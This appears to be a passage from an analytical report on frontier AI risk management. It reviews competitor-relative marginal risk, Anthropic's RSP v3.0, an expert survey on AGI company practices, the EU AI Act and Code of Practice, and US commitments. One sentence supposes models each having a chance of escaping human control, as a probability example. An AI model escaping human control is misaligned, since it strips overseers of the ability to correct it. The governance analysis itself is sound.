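A company can estimate a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline, instead of its total risk. The baseline could be a world without AI models, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), which Schuett co-authored, treats marginal risk as sensible in general but raises serious doubts about using competitors as the baseline.

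By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organizations with safety frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

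The reasoning has some force. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues point out that the company has to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model really has the dangerous capability. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards without knowing whether it had definitely crossed the relevant threshold.
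2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker. Companies often keep safeguards secret, and outsiders can't observe all of them.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. For misuse, this requires that attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both.

The third claim is even harder to defend for accidents. If a model gives harmful health advice, the harm grows with the number of users, whatever other models do. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

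Williams and colleagues also worry about what happens when every company follows the same rule. One careless company could trigger a sudden drop in safeguards across the industry. Safeguards could also weaken gradually, because each company accepts a small increase in risk over a baseline that keeps rising. If ten successive releases each raise the total risk by 5%, it ends up 63% higher. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

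OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer would slow such a decline but not stop it. The objection is based on incentives, though, not on recorded cases of companies lowering their safeguards this way.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind, in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and specified the safeguards required at each one. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if those safeguards weren't ready in time.

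Anthropic (2026) explained this partly by saying that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. These difficulties are a serious problem for Koessler and colleagues' advice, which relies on capability thresholds being the easier kind to evaluate.

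Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. If it paused alone, less careful companies might take the lead.

Schuett and his GovAI colleague Sophie Williams soon published a commentary. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main replacements were:

- **Risk Reports**, every three to six months, which assess the overall and marginal risk from Anthropic's models and explain why it decided to proceed. They also cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally, if these could add significant risk.
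- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap**, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic intends to achieve but doesn't treat as hard commitments.
- **Recommendations for the whole industry**, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. They include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative". They thought that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that admitting to such a risk in a report would cause less alarm than a pause. Other companies might also weaken their promises without publishing anything in return. And Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work, since the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the report.

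Williams and Freund viewed the change more favorably when they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused, and fallen behind. Or it could have formally kept the promise but used an existing escape clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. That would have given it a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an honest change of policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also valued the new information about internal models, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. It had also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

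According to the commentary, critics of the change say that Anthropic let people believe its commitment to pause was binding, and that they now have less reason to trust its new promises. Williams and Freund reply that the commitment was always conditional and that they never thought a pause likely. That explains why they were less disappointed, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because if even specialists expected Anthropic not to pause, the policy misled readers who believed it.

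The commentary is also more lenient than the paper on competitors that Williams and Schuett had published four months earlier. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Competitors therefore have more influence over its safeguards. A new check requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk.

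More broadly, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic report that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high and still proceed, whereas the established process calls for reducing a risk until it is acceptable. By the standards of the practice Schuett wants AI companies to borrow, this is a step backward, even if it makes the company's reasoning easier to see.

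Anthropic kept its lead in outside rankings after the change. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency and relatively well-established safety framework. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. These rankings only compare companies with one another, so even a top grade can't show that a company's risk is acceptable.

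## How expert agreement becomes standards and law

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but not a law. According to Schuett, people have to agree on what good practice is before it can become binding. In spring 2023, he and his colleagues tried to find out how much experts already agreed.

### The 2023 survey

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, mostly from AGI companies, universities and civil society, to rate up to 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. The 51 who responded used a scale from −2 to 2, the same as in the later survey on thresholds. The mean rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement.

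| Practice | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit models before release | 1.8 |
| Pause development if a model is dangerous enough | 1.6 |
| Have a board risk committee | 1.4 |
| Have a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Adopt enterprise risk management | 1.0 |
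| Tell other AGI companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |

Nearly all respondents (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before release. Support was weaker for the four structures that would check those assessments, although three scored close to the average for the whole list. The fourth, enterprise risk management, scored well below average, and 25.5% of respondents answered "I don't know" to that item. Schuett and colleagues attribute this partly to their wording, which used as examples two risk management frameworks that many respondents probably didn't know.

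The statements were deliberately abstract, which probably raised the scores. "Appropriate safety restrictions" are hard to object to and scored 1.8, while more specific ways to restrict a model scored lower, such as releasing it in stages (1.3). The survey also didn't specify when companies should adopt each practice, so one respondent may have meant immediately and another in five years. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of practices that already have broad support, though experts who agree on an abstract statement may still disagree about those details.

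The researchers chose the experts by hand and acknowledge that they probably favored people they knew. They mostly invited specialists in AGI safety and governance, and suggest that later surveys include people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. People from those industries are the most likely to know how a chief risk officer or an internal audit team works in practice, so the survey provides little evidence of what experienced risk managers think of Schuett's proposals.

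About half of the respondents (25) worked at AGI companies. This makes the survey better evidence of what companies might accept, but a less independent judgment of what they should do. Company respondents gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). Schuett and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but their test seems to have counted every rating as a separate observation. Comparing 25 people with 13 could produce a test statistic of at most 325, and they report 325,295. Because one person's ratings tend to be similar, the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks.

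Company employees gave lower ratings to some of the practices that would constrain them most. They rated pausing development 1.4, compared with 1.9 from everyone else, and notifying a government before release 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Twenty-one of the people invited also attended a workshop and discussed obstacles to best practices. Some said that a company might give up profits for safety only if its competitors did the same. Others worried that a record of known risks could become evidence in a lawsuit. A law that binds every company could remove the first obstacle.

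### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

Schuett had already examined such a law in a 2022 paper on Article 9 of the draft AI Act, which requires a risk management system for high-risk AI. Article 9 applies to providers, meaning organizations that develop a high-risk system, or have one developed, to market it or put it into use under their own name. Examples of high-risk systems include software that screens job applications and tools that police use to assess risk. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people use the system or its output in the EU. An AGI company has to comply only if it provides a high-risk system itself, and in 2022 lawmakers still disagreed about whether to extend Article 9 to general-purpose AI.

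High-risk systems must also meet requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Schuett interprets Article 9 as a backup for these, because a system can meet all of them and still be dangerous. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its data is sound and a recruiter can overrule it, but busy recruiters hardly ever do, so qualified people with gaps in their careers rarely get an interview. Article 9 requires the company to look for known and foreseeable risks like this and assess them in much the same steps as under ISO 31000. If a risk is too high, the company changes the design, and if that isn't enough, it adds controls. It also gives users information and, where appropriate, training. It then assesses the remaining risk and repeats the process until that risk is acceptable.

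If the company can't get that far, it has to stop developing and selling the system. The draft did not say this explicitly, but Schuett thinks it follows logically. He also thinks companies should go through the process at least twice, once during development and once before release.

A company could try to escape responsibility by claiming that it didn't foresee a risk. Schuett suggests that the greater the possible harm, the harder a company should have to look for it. It should be extremely difficult to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable.

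The draft did not define "acceptable". Schuett borrows a definition from an international guide to safety standards, which describes acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". He adds that the Act aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Until harmonised standards offered more guidance, companies would have to use their own definitions or adopt someone else's, so in practice a company would be judging society's values when deciding about a product it wants to sell.

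Schuett proposed three amendments, which he thought could also go into the standards. The first would add a passage, compatible with the three lines of defense, on how a company organizes risk management. The second would require evaluating whether the risk management system works, most obviously through internal audit. The third would clarify that the system should reduce risks to individuals, groups and society, not only to the provider.

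### How much risk reduction is enough

The draft also required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this test is unworkable because a company can always add one more safeguard. They prefer the reasonableness test that courts already use in negligence cases. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, no country imposes a speed limit of 5 km per hour, even though it would prevent many deaths, because it would make driving much less useful.

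Their best evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the European Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider cost when reducing risks as far as possible. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew how much risk reduction was enough, and one trade publication advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Companies still weighed costs, but the strict test encouraged them to hide it.

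A reasonableness test has a weakness too, because companies have an interest in overestimating costs and underestimating risks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept this and want uncertainty to count in favor of caution. They suggest a British test under which a company may skip a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They also want regulators and affected people to help decide what is acceptable.

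On that point they are more skeptical than Schuett of leaving the details to standards. Standards bodies consist largely of industry insiders with little experience in human rights, and the "state of the art" they draw on may just be what large companies do. In January 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If industry practice defines acceptable risk, competition can lower the legal standard as well as a company's own standard.

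The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with some of these changes:

| Question | Proposal | Adopted text of Article 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who inside the company is responsible? | Schuett: add a passage on organization | No such passage, although Article 17 requires a framework that sets out staff responsibilities, as the draft already did |
| Does risk management work? | Schuett: require an evaluation, for example by internal audit | Regular "review" as well as updating, but no mention of internal audit |
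| Whose risks count? | Schuett: individuals, groups and society | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| How far must a company reduce risks? | Fraser and Bello y Villarino: as far as is reasonable | As far as "technically feasible", and only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce |

Schuett's third proposal was therefore largely met, the second was met only slightly, and the first was not met within Article 9. Even the third is hard to credit to him because, as he notes, the French government had suggested similar wording while chairing the negotiations among member states. Fraser and Bello y Villarino got part of what they wanted, but the phrase "technically feasible" still leaves out cost.

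Much now depends on the harmonised standard on risk management, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing as prEN 18228. The Commission originally wanted the standards for the Act by April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

The delay has also affected the law. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In Schuett's account, standards come before the law that gives them force, but here lawmakers acted first and then had to reconsider their timetable because the standards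 weren't ready.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A different part of the Act covers the general-purpose models that AGI companies build, with additional duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model. These rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

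Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter expected the systemic risk duties to apply to only about 5–15 companies. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

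| Role | Who might hold it | Closest equivalent in Schuett's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee | The board, which the three lines inform |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Second line |
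| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an audit team or equivalent | Third line |

This arrangement is much closer to what Schuett wants than Article 9 is. Under the Code, a company that copies it exactly is presumed to have divided responsibility properly, but a company can also divide the four roles in another way that suits its structure. Smaller companies have simpler options, such as giving oversight to a single director.

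The Code also differs from Schuett's model, in which research and product leads assess most risks. The Code suggests that the executive responsible for support and monitoring also conduct risk assessments. That takes the assessment away from people who want to release the model. But the risk team then can't independently challenge its own assessments, so the auditors' review matters more.

There is little evidence of Schuett's influence here. Markus Anderljung, his co-author on the 2023 survey and the paper on risk thresholds, was a vice-chair of Working Group 4, which worked on governance, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Gomez and colleagues name Schuett as one of the first to argue for internal audit at AI companies, and write that regulation now reinforces this direction. Neither fact shows that the drafters took the idea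 from him, because the three lines model was already common in banking and they could have found it without reading his work.

The Code's procedure for assessing and reducing systemic risks resembles Article 9's. A company must describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, but largely chooses them itself. It is therefore easier for outsiders to check whether a company applied its criteria than whether those criteria were strict enough.

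### When to write principles and when to write rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, consider how much regulators should leave for companies to decide. A principle might require drivers to go at "a reasonable speed", while a rule sets a speed limit. Rules are easier to enforce and more predictable for companies, but they go out of date and encourage companies to look for loopholes. Volkswagen, for example, designed cars to pass emissions tests that they would have failed on the road. Principles last longer and let companies find better ways to comply, but regulators have to judge each case.

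Schuett and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each requirement, in two stages:

1. Lawmakers ask how specific the requirement should be at most. They should write a detailed rule only if they understand the risk and know what behavior would reduce it. They should also consider how much companies need certainty and how far companies' interests differ from the public's.
2. They decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. This depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose interests match the public's, and whether those higher up can oversee the people they delegate to.

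Experts disagreed in 2024 about which safeguards suited which dangerous capabilities, so a law that listed the safeguards AGI companies must adopt might have required the wrong ones. Schuett and colleagues would only have required companies to have a safety framework and keep risk at an acceptable level. But they thought regulators could already specify what information companies should report about their models. The Code similarly leaves companies considerable freedom in setting their risk criteria, but gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving their model.

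"From Principles to Rules" recommends starting mostly with principles, overseeing companies closely and urgently building up regulators' expertise. Regulators might work permanently in companies' offices. As best practices emerge, the approach should probably become more rule-based. Regulation can also move the other way, as it did in the American nuclear industry. Regulators there began with specific requirements, but these were burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s, they moved toward principles.

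The argument depends on several stated assumptions, including that companies know best how to develop new safety practices and that their interests conflict with the public's. Together, these mean that the people most able to interpret a principle also have a reason to interpret it in their own favor. Schuett and colleagues say it is unclear whether this conflict is a reason to prefer principles or rules, since companies can exploit both. They rely on close oversight to solve the problem.

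They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's safety measures than at writing detailed rules. That may be true, but judging them still requires people who understand the technology. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit, faster hiring, and better ways to attract technical experts. Without such staff, a principle like "keep risk acceptable" would leave companies about as free as they were before. Regulators may also need a long time to turn capability thresholds into precise rules, given the trouble Anthropic has had with them.

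### Commitments in the United States

The United States took a voluntary approach in autumn 2026. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

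Respondents to the 2023 survey broadly supported outside audits, at least of models. An internal safety team is harder to place in Schuett's three-lines model. It belongs to the first line if it designs safeguards for the research leads, and to the second if it challenges their decisions. It could provide the independent assurance of internal audit only if it did neither job and reported to the board.

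Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies have to hire the auditors who could check the controls against those standards.
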